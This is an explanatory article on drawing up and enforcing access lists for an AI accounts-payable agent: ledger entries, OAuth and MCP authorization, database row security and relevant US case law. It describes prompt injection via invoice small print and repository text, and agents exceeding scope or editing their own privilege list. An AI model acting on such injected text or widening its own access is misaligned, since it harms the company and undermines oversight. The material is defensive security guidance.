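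Writing to a system has indirect effects too. A payment request eventually causes a bank transfer, even though the bank isn't listed in the access scope. Treating the transfer as an unauthorized write to the bank would make the queue useless. It is better to record a write's expected effects in the system's entry, as the queue's entry already does for the notice to the supplier. Any effect not recorded there needs a separate decision.

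If the company renames its ledger "Finance Core", it's still the same ledger, and the agent should keep its access once the owner has corrected the entry. If a new system takes over the old name, the new system is unlisted. Software that matches only names would lock the agent out of the ledger and let it into the new system. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn about "squatting", in which an attacker publishes a malicious tool under a legitimate or similar name. An entry should therefore include something harder to imitate than a name, such as a cryptographic certificate.

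An entry grants specific operations, so a new operation on a listed system is unauthorized until somebody grants it. If the ledger's supplier adds a button that exports every bill to a file, an entry that permits only reading bills, creating them and appending notes doesn't cover the export. A plain "read-write" entry is more ambiguous, because somebody could argue that exporting is a kind of reading.

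The agencies advise companies to approve particular versions of a tool, which makes the policy clearer because each update requires a new review. However, an update may also fix a security flaw, and the agencies want third-party components to be up to date. A company that takes six weeks to review an update could be running software with a known flaw all that time. It therefore needs a faster process for security fixes, with any new operations switched off until someone has reviewed them.

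### A permission doesn't cover every purpose

A request needs a matching entry to be authorized, but the entry doesn't authorize it for every purpose. The subscription renewal in OpenAI's example would pass the decision rule as an ordinary write to the payment-request queue, leaving the company with a new contract that nobody agreed to. OpenAI recommends limiting the agent's authority to its task and adding an independent approval step, so that routine invoices go through and new commitments go to a person.

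In accounts payable, the queue could require each request to cite an existing purchase order. A renewal without one would go to a manager. This check would catch OpenAI's example but miss subtler misuse. If an email persuaded the agent to pay a supplier's genuine bill three weeks early, the request would cite a real purchase order and pass.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) uses the term "scope violation" for both kinds of excess and defines it as an agent exceeding its intended task, authority or access boundaries. In its example, a company wants a procurement agent to suggest vendors, but the agent emails a supplier to ask for a quote. If the agent had permission to send email so that it could share its suggestions with colleagues, the decision rule would also have allowed the message to the supplier.

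The broad definition is useful for reporting incidents, but a company should record the two kinds separately. Software can detect use of an unlisted system from the tool call alone, and the remedy is usually a better barrier or a corrected list. Detecting a wrong purpose requires knowing what the task was.

### What "authorized" means in law

US law makes a similar distinction between entering a forbidden place and misusing a permitted one. The main authority is the Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, searched a police database for a license plate in exchange for money. His login was valid, but department policy allowed searches only for law enforcement. Prosecutors charged him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. The Court held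 that a person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information from files, folders, databases or other areas that are off limits to them. An improper motive for obtaining information that is otherwise available isn't enough. The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry, because a person either can or can't enter an area. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points to a footnote suggesting that the gate might be a form of authentication, such as a password. The Court didn't settle whether a written policy can also close a gate. An agent that opens an unlisted dashboard with no login page therefore breaks the company's rule but may not break this law.

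Five years later, a federal appeals court considered how the same law applies to an AI agent. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose assistant can shop on Amazon for the user. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products weren't permitted in the store, and sued in November 2025. The technical arrangement mattered, according to the National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*. The assistant works in a browser on the user's own computer and sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's.

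In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, concluding that the user of Perplexity's assistant, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It limited its decision to the facts before it and said it wasn't creating a new legal regime for agents. In September it rejected a further request from Amazon and left the ruling in place (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*).

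The outcome might differ for an agent whose provider logs in to websites from its own servers. In 2016 the same court decided that Facebook could revoke another company's access even though Facebook's users had voluntarily shared their login details with that company, according to Mondaq, a site that publishes legal commentary. Such a provider might look more like that company than like Perplexity.

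The users' position is also uncertain. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and comments on the ruling alongside McCarthy, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against the users. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate its users' access through its terms of service. If a company lists an outside website in its agent's access scope, the entry records only the company's own permission, and the website's owner may still object.

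In late September 2026, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had sent the agents there. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that the group wants an injunction to stop OpenAI's technology from accessing other parties' computers without authorization. The group doesn't claim to be a victim and bases its right to sue on California's unfair competition law. OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

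The Ninth Circuit's reasoning may help OpenAI less than it helped Perplexity, because the agents were attempting a cybersecurity evaluation and no shopper was directing them. But the California law prohibits intentional access, so the court may have to decide whose intention counts when several hundred agents act on their own. A company can avoid that question in its own access rules by classifying any visit to an unlisted system as unauthorized, whether or not anybody intended it.

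### The default setting in Google Workspace

Google Workspace, a package of email, documents and other office software, has a permissive default for AI agents: according to Google, they can request access to all Google data. An administrator can change this for each agent by choosing one of three levels:

- Trusted: the agent has access to all Workspace services, including restricted ones.
- Specific Google data: the agent can request only the permissions that the administrator selects.
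- Blocked: the agent can't access any Google data, but it can still do tasks that don't require it.

Google calls the individual permissions "OAuth scopes", after OAuth, a common standard for giving software access to an account. An OAuth scope is closer to one entry in an access scope than to the whole scope.

An administrator can also change the default for all Workspace agents, but only to trusted or blocked. To come close to a closed list, they would set the default to blocked, then select specific data for each agent that needs it. If the invoice mailbox were in Gmail, for example, the accounts-payable agent could have permission to read mail and nothing else from Google.

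Under the original default, an employee's new agent can request any Google data before an administrator has reviewed the agent. A request may still fail, but no administrator has ruled out access to any of the data. This resembles the problem of the 41st system, because a new system adds a column to Lampson's access matrix and a new agent adds a row, and default deny has to leave the new cells empty in both cases. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners likewise tell organizations to deny access to any agent that isn't in a trusted registry.

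Even the blocked level applies only to Google's data. A blocked agent may still use other sources, such as web search, and could send a supplier's bank account number out in a query. The company needs a separate control for those sources.

Changes to these settings usually take effect quickly, but Google warns that they can take up to 24 hours. An administrator can also pause an agent's access to data. A Workspace work agent then stops its current tasks immediately, while an agent in Gemini Enterprise, another Google product, loses access to Google data but may finish its existing tasks and still accepts new ones.

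## Drawing up the list, protecting it and keeping it current

The accounts-payable agent's entry now allows it to read bills in the ledger, create new ones, and append notes and corrections. The entry also needs a reason for the access, the part of the ledger it covers, a responsible person and an end date so that it can be reviewed properly.

### Writing the ledger entry

Drawing up the list starts with the agent's purpose. Microsoft recommends writing down what each agent may do and why. "Help the finance team with supplier accounts" would be too broad, because it could justify access to almost anything in the department. "Record suppliers' bills that match a purchase order, and request payment" is narrow enough for a reviewer to check each permission against it.

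Next, the company finds out which data the work needs. A bookkeeper who does the job can go through a few bills and write down what each step uses and changes. To record a bill, the agent needs the bill number, supplier, purchase-order number, amount and dates. It also needs to see earlier bills so it doesn't record the same one twice. It doesn't need suppliers' bank account numbers, as long as the finance team pays from details it has verified itself.

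The entry can then cover the whole system or only part of it. Databases keep information in tables, where each row is one record (a bill, say) and each column is one kind of information (the amount). In the ledger, the levels look like this:

- system: all the accounts, including loans and tax
- table: supplier bills only
- rows: bills from the past 24 months
- columns: everything the bookkeeper listed, but no bank account numbers

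Access to files and email is usually set by folder. The agent could have access to the mailbox's folder of new invoices but not to the folder of the finance team's disputes with suppliers over late payment.

Limiting access by column and row can exclude much of a table's data. Suppose the table holds 20,000 bills with 25 columns each, or 500,000 values. Limiting the agent to 8 columns and the 6,000 bills from the past two years leaves 48,000 values, just under a tenth. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the user who asked. The bot does need access to the calendar system, but its entry on the list covers far too many rows.

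Some ledger software grants permissions only on whole tables. The company can then create a view, a saved query that presents selected rows and columns as a separate table, and name that view in the entry. Row limits also prevent the agent from doing some legitimate work. For example, an agent limited to recent bills has to pass a dispute over a three-year-old bill to a person.

After settling the level, the company sets the designation, here the finer version of "read-write", and names an owner. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, quotes Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio, who thinks the business leader who approved the agent's use should own the outcome, while the head of security should own the limits on its access. It seems sensible to involve the person responsible for the ledger as well, because the head of accounts payable wants the invoices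 done quickly and has little reason to refuse the agent anything.

Many companies haven't named an owner. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 15% of respondents said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner. Delinea (2026), which sells identity-security software, surveyed 1,000 senior finance leaders in the US and the UK for a report published in October. Only 22% said their company had a single named owner for each application.

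The last step is to give each entry an expiry date, so that somebody reconsiders it even if nothing has gone wrong. Microsoft's *Apply zero-trust identity to agent networks* describes expiration and ownership settings for an agent's identity as a whole. Separate dates for each entry allow finer control, since the agent may need the mailbox for years and the ledger's notes for a month. Invoice processing stops when the ledger entry expires, so the owner needs a reminder some weeks ahead, and 31 December would be a poor choice for a finance system.

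The complete entry is:

| Field | Ledger entry |
|---|---|
| System | Accounting ledger, live version, identified by its certificate |
| Purpose | Record suppliers' bills that match a purchase order and check their payment status |
| Data | Supplier-bills table, past 24 months: bill number, supplier, purchase-order number, amount, bill date, due date, payment status, notes |
| Designation | Read; create new bills; append notes and correcting entries |
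| Expected effects | New bills enter the month-end accounts |
| Owner | Head of accounts payable, by name |
| Approver | Financial controller, by name |
| Approved | 1 October 2026 |
| Expires | 31 March 2027 |
| Review early if | The ledger, its connector or the agent's task changes |

### Learning the list from a trial run

Going through the work by hand to draw up the list is slow. An obvious shortcut is to give the agent full access for a few weeks, record everything it uses and turn that record into the list.

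Researchers have automated parts of drawing up the list. *AgentGuardian* (2026) describes software that records an agent's tool calls during a staging phase, works out their usual order, and generates rules about the inputs each tool may receive. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026) describes a program that learns from audit logs the smallest workable set of tools for each of six types of task, choosing among 17 tools. Its training gives a weight of 1 to completing the task, 0.3 to avoiding surplus tools and 5 to avoiding calls that a safety filter blocks. With those weights, withholding a necessary tool probably lowers the score more than offering a harmless spare one, so the training somewhat favors keeping tools of doubtful use. The program also has fixed limits that the learning can't override. For example, the agent never gets the tools that start new sessions or further agents.

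Any such method is weak because the logs record what the agent used, which may be more than it needed. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that agents often choose an over-privileged tool when one with fewer privileges would do. If the accounts-payable agent used the payroll system to look up someone's manager during the trial, a list based on the logs would include payroll. If a fraudulent invoice steered the agent during the trial, the list could include any system the fraudster wanted it to use.

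The logs also miss rare work. Suppose one invoice in 500 is a credit note, which reverses an earlier bill. A trial of 300 invoices has a 55% chance of containing none, because (499/500)^300 ≈ 0.55. The company would need about 1,500 invoices to reduce that chance to 5%. A trial in June would still miss the year-end accounts, however many invoices it included.

To narrow the agent's permissions to what it needs, the company can withdraw one and run the same invoices again. If the results don't change, the agent probably didn't need that permission for those invoices. The company should leave it off while testing the next one, because two permissions can substitute for each other. For example, if the agent can find a supplier's address in both the ledger and the purchase-order database, it can do the work without access to one of them, but it needs at least one.

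A trial with full access to live systems also exposes real payroll data to an agent whose behaviour nobody knows yet. The agencies recommend testing in a sandbox, an isolated environment, before deployment and then increasing access in phases. Starting from the bookkeeper's list is therefore better than granting full access and cutting back. The agent works within the list, software logs each refusal, and the owner decides whether the agent needed the access. The trial logs are still useful for finding permissions to remove.

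### What a written list gives defenders

An auditor can read a written list of four entries in a few minutes and question each one. If there is no list, the auditor has to reconstruct the agent's access from the settings of 40 systems, which show what the agent can do but not what anyone meant it to do.

The list is also a baseline for alerts. If the agent handles 200 invoices a day, it makes at least 800 tool calls. If one of those calls tries to open payroll, which isn't on the list, software can raise an alert without a statistical model of the agent's normal behaviour. Checking calls against the list doesn't detect misuse of access that the list permits.

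A baseline is useful only if the organization checks the agent's actions against it. Delinea (2026) surveyed 2,254 IT and security leaders and 2,250 other employees in eight countries. Among the leaders, 99.7% said their organization had a formal policy on the data AI tools could access, but only about half said it checked access against the policy in real time. The survey also found that 87% of organizations had seen an AI tool access sensitive data beyond its scope in the past year. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* describes these cases as reported or suspected, so not all are confirmed. Fewer than one in five organizations detected the latest case as it happened. These figures come from a vendor that sells products for this problem.

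A company with a list can estimate the worst case before an incident. OpenAI uses the term "effective blast radius" for the harm that remains possible once controls are in force, and "maximum completed effect" for the most serious result an agent can produce before somebody else has to make a decision.

Suppose the company pays requests below €10,000 without human approval, and the queue accepts 50 requests a day from the agent. Someone who took over the agent could make the company pay almost €500,000 a day that it doesn't owe. A finance director who sees that figure in advance can decide to halve it. The word "write" doesn't specify either limit, so the queue's entry should record both. The harm from reading is harder to estimate in euros, but the company can say which 6,000 bills a thief could have copied. These estimates assume that the entries are accurate and that software enforces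 them.

### Entries that look narrower than they are

An access list can look precise and still grant far too much. Salesforce, a widely used system for customer records, has a one-line permission called "View All Data" that a hurried reviewer might approve as a single read permission. *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026), an article by Cyera, which sells data-security software, explains that this permission overrides the normal sharing rules and opens every record in the organization's Salesforce system. "Modify All Data" adds the power to change and delete those records. Cyera found that organizations had granted both permissions far more widely than they intended.

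Even a long technical name may not show how much data an agent can reach. An example command from Microsoft gives an agent a contributor role on one account in Cosmos DB, the company's cloud database service. The command spells out the account's full path, but an account can hold many databases.

A folder entry can become broader without anyone editing it. If the agent may read "Shared/Finance" and a colleague saves a spreadsheet of redundancies there, the agent can immediately read that too. Default deny doesn't prevent this, because it blocks only unlisted systems and the folder is already listed. At every review, the reviewer can count the records each entry opens to look for entries that have grown.

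The agencies warn that agents may gain access beyond their intended privilege when allow lists are incomplete or outdated. An outdated list can still grant access for a task that ended last year. An incomplete list should normally block too much, because unlisted systems are unauthorized. It grants too much only when it omits a restriction. For example, an entry that names the ledger connector but not its permitted operations may let the agent use every operation the connector offers.

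Blocking too much also causes problems. If the company moves its purchase orders to a new database and forgets to add it to the list, the agent can't read them and invoices pile up. Somebody under pressure may then get the work moving again by giving the agent much broader access.

### How much of the list the agent should see

If a company includes the access scope in the agent's prompt, the instructions it receives before it starts work, an attacker who gets the agent to read their text can ask it to repeat those instructions. The agencies warn that leaked instructions could show malicious actors how a system works. In accounts payable, for example, an attacker might learn that requests below €10,000 need no approval and send a false bill for €9,900.

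Prohibitions can reveal even more than permissions. Anyone who extracts an instruction never to open the folder "Acquisition of Northgate" learns that the company is planning an acquisition and where to look for the details.

On the other hand, an agent that doesn't know its limits will keep running into them. It wastes calls, and its harmless mistakes fill the logs with alerts that make a real attack harder to notice. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) offers some evidence that instructions help. The paper describes a model trained to use the least privilege necessary, which it kept doing without being told to when the interfaces were similar to those in its training. On ToolPrivBench, a benchmark with unfamiliar tools, the trained and untrained models performed about equally under the default prompt, but the trained model used excessive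 privileges far less often when the prompt asked for least privilege.

However, instructions alone weren't enough. In another test, both models received the same least-privilege rules, and the trained model scored 34 points higher on completing tasks safely.

The prompts in these experiments contained rules about using privileges, so the results don't show that an agent needs a full inventory of the company's systems. The agent needs a list of its own tools anyway, and the prompt can add that it may use only those tools, only for the listed operations, and should ask a person if it needs anything else. The prompt can leave out payment thresholds, the names of forbidden systems, the owners' names and other agents' entries. Those can stay in the software that checks the calls.

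Refusal messages need the same care. A short message such as "Access denied; ask the finance team" is enough for the agent. The name of the blocked system and the rule that blocked it belong in a log for the people who run the agent.

Keeping these details private makes an attacker's work harder, but the company should assume that the list will eventually leak. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles, open design, is that protection shouldn't depend on attackers not knowing how it works. If a published copy of the access scope would let a stranger into the ledger, the ledger's own protection is too weak, and keeping the list secret won't fix that.

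Unauthorized changes to the list are more dangerous than leaks of it. If the list is a settings file on a shared drive the agent can write to, the agent can give itself access to the payroll system. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend prohibiting agents from modifying their own privileges, logging every privilege change and auditing the changes regularly. The list should be stored where no agent has write access, and a second person should approve each edit. These precautions matter most for coding agents, because companies often store access rules in the same repositories as their code.

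### How access grows

An agent's permissions can grow over time, as with the broad "Reader" role that later gained write access. Microsoft also warns about teams that grant an owner or administrator role to get a pilot working and never reduce it.

Nandakumara says it's hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and nobody wants to disrupt a workflow that has become useful. Companies plan to tighten access once they understand the agent better, "but that day rarely comes". The survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers that Zorz reports fits this explanation. Most respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat, but only a quarter of respondents chose explicitly defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, making it the least-chosen option.

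Some of the pressure comes from colleagues. An earlier survey by Delinea (2026), published in March, covered more than 2,000 IT decision-makers whose organizations used or were testing AI. It found that 90% of organizations pressed their security teams to loosen identity controls for AI projects, and that 59% lacked a workable alternative to standing privileged access, meaning powerful permissions that are always in force.

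An agent's access can also grow while its list stays the same. OpenAI gives the example of a read-only connector that gains a write action in an update. Suppose the purchase-order entry names a connector with two tools, one to find an order and one to display it. If the supplier adds a third tool that changes orders, software that checks only the connector's name will let the agent use the new tool.

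The company can prevent this by storing a fingerprint of every approved tool's name, description and inputs, and comparing it whenever the connector starts. A new or altered tool has no matching fingerprint, so it stays off until the owner has reviewed it. This check misses changes that a supplier makes to a tool's behavior on its own servers without altering the description. Even then, a read-only account on the purchase-order database would stop the agent from changing an order.

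### Renewing and removing permissions

Microsoft recommends reviewing access regularly, removing stale permissions and requiring re-approval when a workflow changes materially. The company using the agent has to decide which changes are material. OpenAI suggests reviewing an agent when it gains new tools, data access or autonomy, or moves to a new execution environment. Allowing the agent to email a new group of suppliers would probably count as a material change, while rewording the greeting in its emails wouldn't.

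The re-approval should cover the whole entry, not just the addition. If the accounts-payable agent starts handling credit notes, the reviewer should ask what access a new agent with the expanded job would need. The team with the "Reader" role skipped this question.

Expiry dates remove permissions that nobody remembers. A permission that is no longer needed would otherwise last until somebody notices it. With a six-month limit, it lasts at most another six months, and three on average if it becomes unnecessary at a random moment. However, owners may renew everything with one click. A renewal form that shows how often the agent used each permission, and drops any that the owner doesn't select, would at least require a decision about each one.

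Help Net Security reports that 42% of IT and security leaders in Delinea's September survey said they had no automatic way to remove AI access when a session ended. Only 36% of the survey's IT respondents could always trace access to sensitive data back to the person who authorized it, and when nobody knows who granted a permission, it's hard to find someone willing to remove it.

The company should also periodically compare the list with the agents that are actually running, as the agencies recommend. It can check each entry's permissions the same way. If the ledger's own settings still let an agent delete bills, correcting the access scope on the list won't prevent it from doing so.

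### What the 96% figure measures

Unused permissions are the easiest to remove, and a widely repeated statistic suggests that there are a great many of them. It comes from a joint study by Cyera and Oso, which both sell access-control products. Oso's *The 96% Blind Spot*, a press release of 19 March 2026, says they analyzed 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion application permissions, an average of 1,500 per worker.

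Sources differ on what the 96% figure for unused access measures. According to Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), workers left 96% of their granted permissions unused over 90 days. Cyera gives the same figure but explains that in most applications, 96 in 100 workers never opened the system. An article in SC Media says that 96% of employees don't fully use their access, which would be true even if each of them used nearly all of it.

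Oso's report lists unused permissions and inactive workers as separate findings, so the headline figure of 96% refers to permissions. The two findings are hard to reconcile, though, because the report also says that active workers used 17% of their permissions. If everyone held the same number of permissions, the 4% of workers who were active would have used 0.04 × 0.17, or about 0.7%, of the total, leaving more than 99% unused. The 96% could still be right if active workers held about 24% of all permissions, since 0.24 × 0.17 ≈ 0.04, or if a few applications that almost everyone uses account for much of the activity.

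The 17% figure is more useful for drawing up an access scope because it describes people who actually work in the application. An agent that inherited such a person's account would receive about six times as many permissions as the person uses. But the study measured workers, and their habits are only a rough guide to what an agent needs.

The study's counting method also misses some excess access. Oso defines a permission as an action on a type of resource, so a worker who is allowed to read 500 sales records and opens only one counts as having fully used that permission. The excess at the row level shows up in a separate finding that workers touched only 9% of the sensitive data they could reach.

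Ninety days is too short a period to establish that every unused permission is safe to remove. Cyera claims that companies can revoke unused access without anyone noticing, but a permission that the finance team uses only for the annual accounts would look unused for three quarters of the year. If the company revoked it, the team would find it missing when the accounts were due in January.

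## Where the scope is enforced and under whose identity

Suppose the small print of an invoice leads the accounts-payable agent to try to change bill 4417 from €1,800 to €18,000. The ledger's entry in the agent's scope doesn't grant updates, so this write is unauthorized. Whether the amount changes anyway depends on what lies between the model and the ledger.

### Six places to stop a write

The company can start with the prompt, by instructing the agent never to change a recorded bill. The model still has the invoice and the reason for the change in its context at this point, so it may notice something odd. But the instruction is only text that makes a call to change the bill less likely, and the invoice's small print works against it. No program checks the call against either.

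A check enforces the access scope only if nothing the model writes can override its refusal. OpenAI calls instructions alone "a weak defense" and gives the example of a coding agent asked to fix a bug. The code repository contains text telling the agent to install an unapproved component and switch off a security test. The agent may follow these instructions and propose the change, but the repository's policies stop the change from reaching production. A second model that reviews each call can flag strange requests for a person to check, but OpenAI advises against relying on it alone to prevent actions that must not happen automatically.

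Next, the application chooses which tools to describe to the model. If the ledger has separate tools for creating and updating bills, the application can leave out the update tool. But hiding a tool doesn't block calls to it. If the application forwards any tool name the model produces, the model can copy the hidden tool's name from the fraudster's small print and the call will still work. Hiding also fails when a single ledger tool handles every kind of edit, because the application draws up the list before there are any inputs to inspect. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a server's tool list no longer varies between connections under the July 2026 revision of MCP. The application or a gateway is therefore the natural place to filter the list for each agent.

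A gateway receives the complete tool call, including the agent's identity, the tool and its inputs. It can look up the agent's permissions for the ledger, find no permission to update, and refuse the call before it reaches the ledger. But it identifies the action from the tool's name and inputs, so a tool called "add note" that also rewrites amounts gets through. The gateway also can't check calls that bypass it, which is possible if the agent can run scripts that connect directly to the ledger.

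The agent's token accompanies the request whether it comes from a script or the gateway, so if the token covers only reading and creating bills, the ledger can reject an update from either. But the token's contents are set when it is issued and include nothing about bill 4417. Anyone who copies an ordinary token can also use it until it expires.

The ledger enforces its own access rules where the record is stored. It can compare the old amount with the new one, or refuse every change to a recorded bill, however the request arrives. These rules don't stop an agent from changing bills if the connector logs in with an administrator's account, because administrators are allowed to change them.

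A firewall controls which machines can exchange traffic. It can block the agent from connecting to payroll, or stop scripts on the agent's machine from bypassing the gateway. It can't distinguish a ledger update from a lookup, because both go to the same address and encryption usually hides the contents.

The table compares three attempts. In the first two, the agent changes bill 4417, once with the ledger tool and once with a script that uses the same credential. In the third, it creates a false bill, which its entry allows.

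| Check | Change with the tool | Change with a script | False new bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Tool list | Stops it if updating is a separate tool | No effect | No effect |
| Gateway | Stops it | No effect | Stops it only if the policy checks purchase orders |
| Credential | Stops it if the token separates create from update | Same | No effect |
| Ledger's rules | Stop it | Stop it | Stop it only if the ledger checks purchase orders |
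| Network | No effect | Stops it if scripts can't connect to the ledger | No effect |

### Why checks belong close to the ledger

OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, so that a payment system enforces the payment threshold and a repository blocks unsafe changes to its code. A control placed there applies to every program that uses the system. If five programs can write to a ledger, including the agent's connector and the month-end program, a rule in the ledger covers all five and any added later, while a rule in the connector covers only the connector.

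There is still a fair argument for the gateway, because many business systems have crude permissions, and some can't distinguish creating a bill from changing one. Configuring 40 systems separately for 12 agents could mean 480 sets of settings, while the gateway needs 12 lists. The gateway can also take account of the agent's task, which the ledger has no information about. A company with an old ledger may have to rely on the gateway for the finer distinctions. It should then use the firewall to block every other route from the agent to the ledger.

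Distance also matters when the company withdraws access. Suppose it stops the agent at noon, and the agent's token is valid until one o'clock. The gateway can refuse new calls immediately, but the ledger may still accept a copy of the token until it expires. OpenAI treats stopping the agent and revoking its authority as separate operations because ending a task may not invalidate a token that another service already has, and revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way.

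### Turning the entry into a technical permission

With OAuth, an authorization server issues an access token, and the system that holds the data, called the resource server, accepts or rejects it. The ledger entry translates most simply into a pair of OAuth scopes, perhaps "bills:read" and "bills:create". The ledger's developers decide what each scope permits, so "bills:create" could allow far more than its name suggests.

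A label also doesn't identify the system where the token is valid. If the ledger and a test copy accept tokens from the same authorization server, a token meant for one may work at the other. RFC 8707, a 2020 standard, adds a "resource" parameter that lets the application name the system it wants to use. The authorization server can then issue a token for that system alone, and every other system should reject it. This works only if each system checks the token's intended recipient, called its audience.

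Scopes become awkward when a permission depends on details. A separate scope for every purchase order would mean thousands of labels. RFC 9396, published in 2023, lets the application request a structured permission instead. For the chairs, where the purchase order covers 180 at €60 each, the request might contain:

- type: supplier bill
- action: create
- identifier: the purchase-order number
- maximum amount: €10,800

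The standard supplies the format and a few common fields, including the action and the identifier. The ledger's developers have to define the maximum-amount field and write the code that enforces it. If the ledger ignores that field, the company will think the request limits the amount when it doesn't.

If the ledger keeps its bills in PostgreSQL, the company can also express the entry in the database itself. It creates a role for the agent and grants it the columns on the bookkeeper's list, then adds a rule for rows:

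```sql
GRANT SELECT (bill_no, supplier, po_no, amount, bill_date,
              due_date, status) ON supplier_bills TO ap_agent;
GRANT INSERT ON supplier_bills TO ap_agent;
GRANT SELECT, INSERT ON bill_notes TO ap_agent;

ALTER TABLE supplier_bills ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY recent_bills ON supplier_bills FOR SELECT TO ap_agent
  USING (bill_date >= current_date - interval '24 months');
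CREATE POLICY new_bills ON supplier_bills FOR INSERT TO ap_agent
  WITH CHECK (true);
```

The role has no UPDATE or DELETE permission, so the database rejects the change to bill 4417. Once row-level security is on, PostgreSQL applies default deny to rows and returns only those that a policy allows. Notes have moved to a separate table because adding text to a column of an existing bill counts as an update. That table also needs a row policy if notes on older bills are confidential.

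The table's owner normally bypasses row-level security, and a database superuser always does. If the connector logs in as the owner, the policies have no effect. If all 12 agents share one database role, the database can't distinguish between them, and the role needs the combined permissions of all 12.

### What the MCP authorization specification covers

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) applies OAuth to the connection between an agent's application and a remote MCP server. The process goes roughly as follows:

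1. The application sends the server a request without a token.
2. The server refuses. Its reply indicates where to find information about its authorization server, and should list the scopes the request needs.
3. The application asks the authorization server for a token and names the MCP server it wants to use. The user approves the request in a browser.
4. The application attaches the token to every request it sends.
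5. The server checks that the token is valid and that its audience is this particular server.

Parecki (2025), who contributes to OAuth standards, reported in June 2025 that the revised MCP specification no longer required MCP servers to issue tokens or authenticate users, because a separate authorization server now did so. The revision also made RFC 8707 compulsory, which means clients use a resource parameter to name the server a token is for. den.dev's *Update To MCP Authorization Spec* illustrates the risk this addresses with a customer who searches for an MCP server to manage travel plans and finds a convincing fake. The fake server could send the customer to a genuine authorization server, collect the resulting token and use it at a genuine travel service. With the resource parameter, the token's audience is the fake server, so the genuine service rejects it.

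Deployments have also become more complicated than an application talking to a service. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) notes that a typical one may involve several systems and organizations. An application that deals with many authorization servers could mistake one server's reply for another's. The current specification therefore requires the application to record which server it expects a reply from and, if the reply identifies its sender, to check that the two match.

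A token may grant too little access. In the specification's example, an application with the "files:read" scope tries to change a file, and the server responds that it needs "files:write". The application can then request a new token, and it should ask for the scopes it requested before along with the new one so that it doesn't lose access it still needs. This makes the agent's authority accumulate over a long session. An application may also start with too much access. If the server's refusal doesn't specify any scopes, the application requests every scope in the server's published list. That list should contain only the minimum for basic functions, but a careless developer could include every scope.

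The MCP specification makes authorization optional and leaves much of the enforcement to others. Servers that run on the user's machine and communicate over standard input and output should take their credentials from the environment instead of using the specification's authorization process, and those credentials may include a password that grants broad access. The specification also doesn't cover how the authorization server is implemented. The MCP server's developers decide which scopes exist, which tools each scope allows and which records a tool may return.

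The token gives the agent access only to the MCP server. The server is not allowed to pass that token on, so it needs another credential to open the ledger. If that credential belongs to an administrator, the agent's narrow token protects the ledger only as long as the server's code is correct.

### One set of permissions for programs and web pages

Many business systems offer both a programming interface (API) and a website. If a company restricts only the API, its agent may still be able to do the same things through the website. In *AC4A*, Sharma and Grossman (2026) describe a framework that applies the same permissions to both routes. They believe it is the first to control browser agents' access to individual resources.

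A permission in AC4A combines an action with a position in a resource hierarchy that the application's developers define. A calendar's hierarchy might be Year, Month and Day, so permission to read Year(2026) includes every month and day in 2026, while Year(2026)::Month(March) covers one month. A question mark matches any value, so Year(?)::Month(January) covers every January. The usual actions are read, write and create. An agent with only create permission can add events but not alter existing ones. Write includes deletion, so this division is coarser than the one in the ledger entry, but developers can define a separate action for deletion.

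When the agent makes a call or uses a page, AC4A works out what permission the step requires and subtracts what the agent has. Suppose the ledger uses the same hierarchy, and the agent may read bills from March and April 2026. It asks for a report that covers March to May:

1. Needed: read March, April and May.
2. Subtract the March permission. April and May remain.
3. Subtract the April permission. May remains.
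4. The agent has no other read permissions, so AC4A refuses the request.

Permission to write May's bills wouldn't help, because AC4A checks each action separately. The developers supply the function that does the subtraction. It may report more as missing than really is, which would block some legitimate requests, but it must never leave out something the agent lacks permission for.

The same check works on a website because the developers link its elements to the hierarchy. For example, the "save" button beside a March bill could require write permission for March 2026. The system then no longer has to guess what an agent's click will change. Sharma and Grossman apply the framework to a flight booking that involves Outlook Calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet.

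AC4A treats the agent and its model as untrusted. An agent asked to find room for a meeting might try to delete existing events, but it can't without write permission. The application's developers, however, are treated as fully trusted. If they label a delete button as a read, an agent with read permission can use it. AC4A also can't prevent inference. An agent allowed to read only this week's calendar can see that a meeting recurs weekly and work out part of next week's. The larger obstacle is probably that every business software supplier would have to describe its resources this way, and few have much reason to start before their customers demand it.

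### Whose permissions apply

The payroll clerk in the company's access matrix can read the ledger, and can read and write payroll. Suppose the clerk asks the accounts-payable agent about a bill from the firm that supplies the payroll software. With A for the agent's permissions and U for the clerk's:

- A = {(mailbox, read), (purchase orders, read), (ledger, read), (ledger, create), (ledger, append), (queue, write)}
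- U = {(ledger, read), (payroll, read), (payroll, write)}

The company has three ways to set up the agent's access:

| Arrangement | Permissions in force | Result |
|---|---|---|
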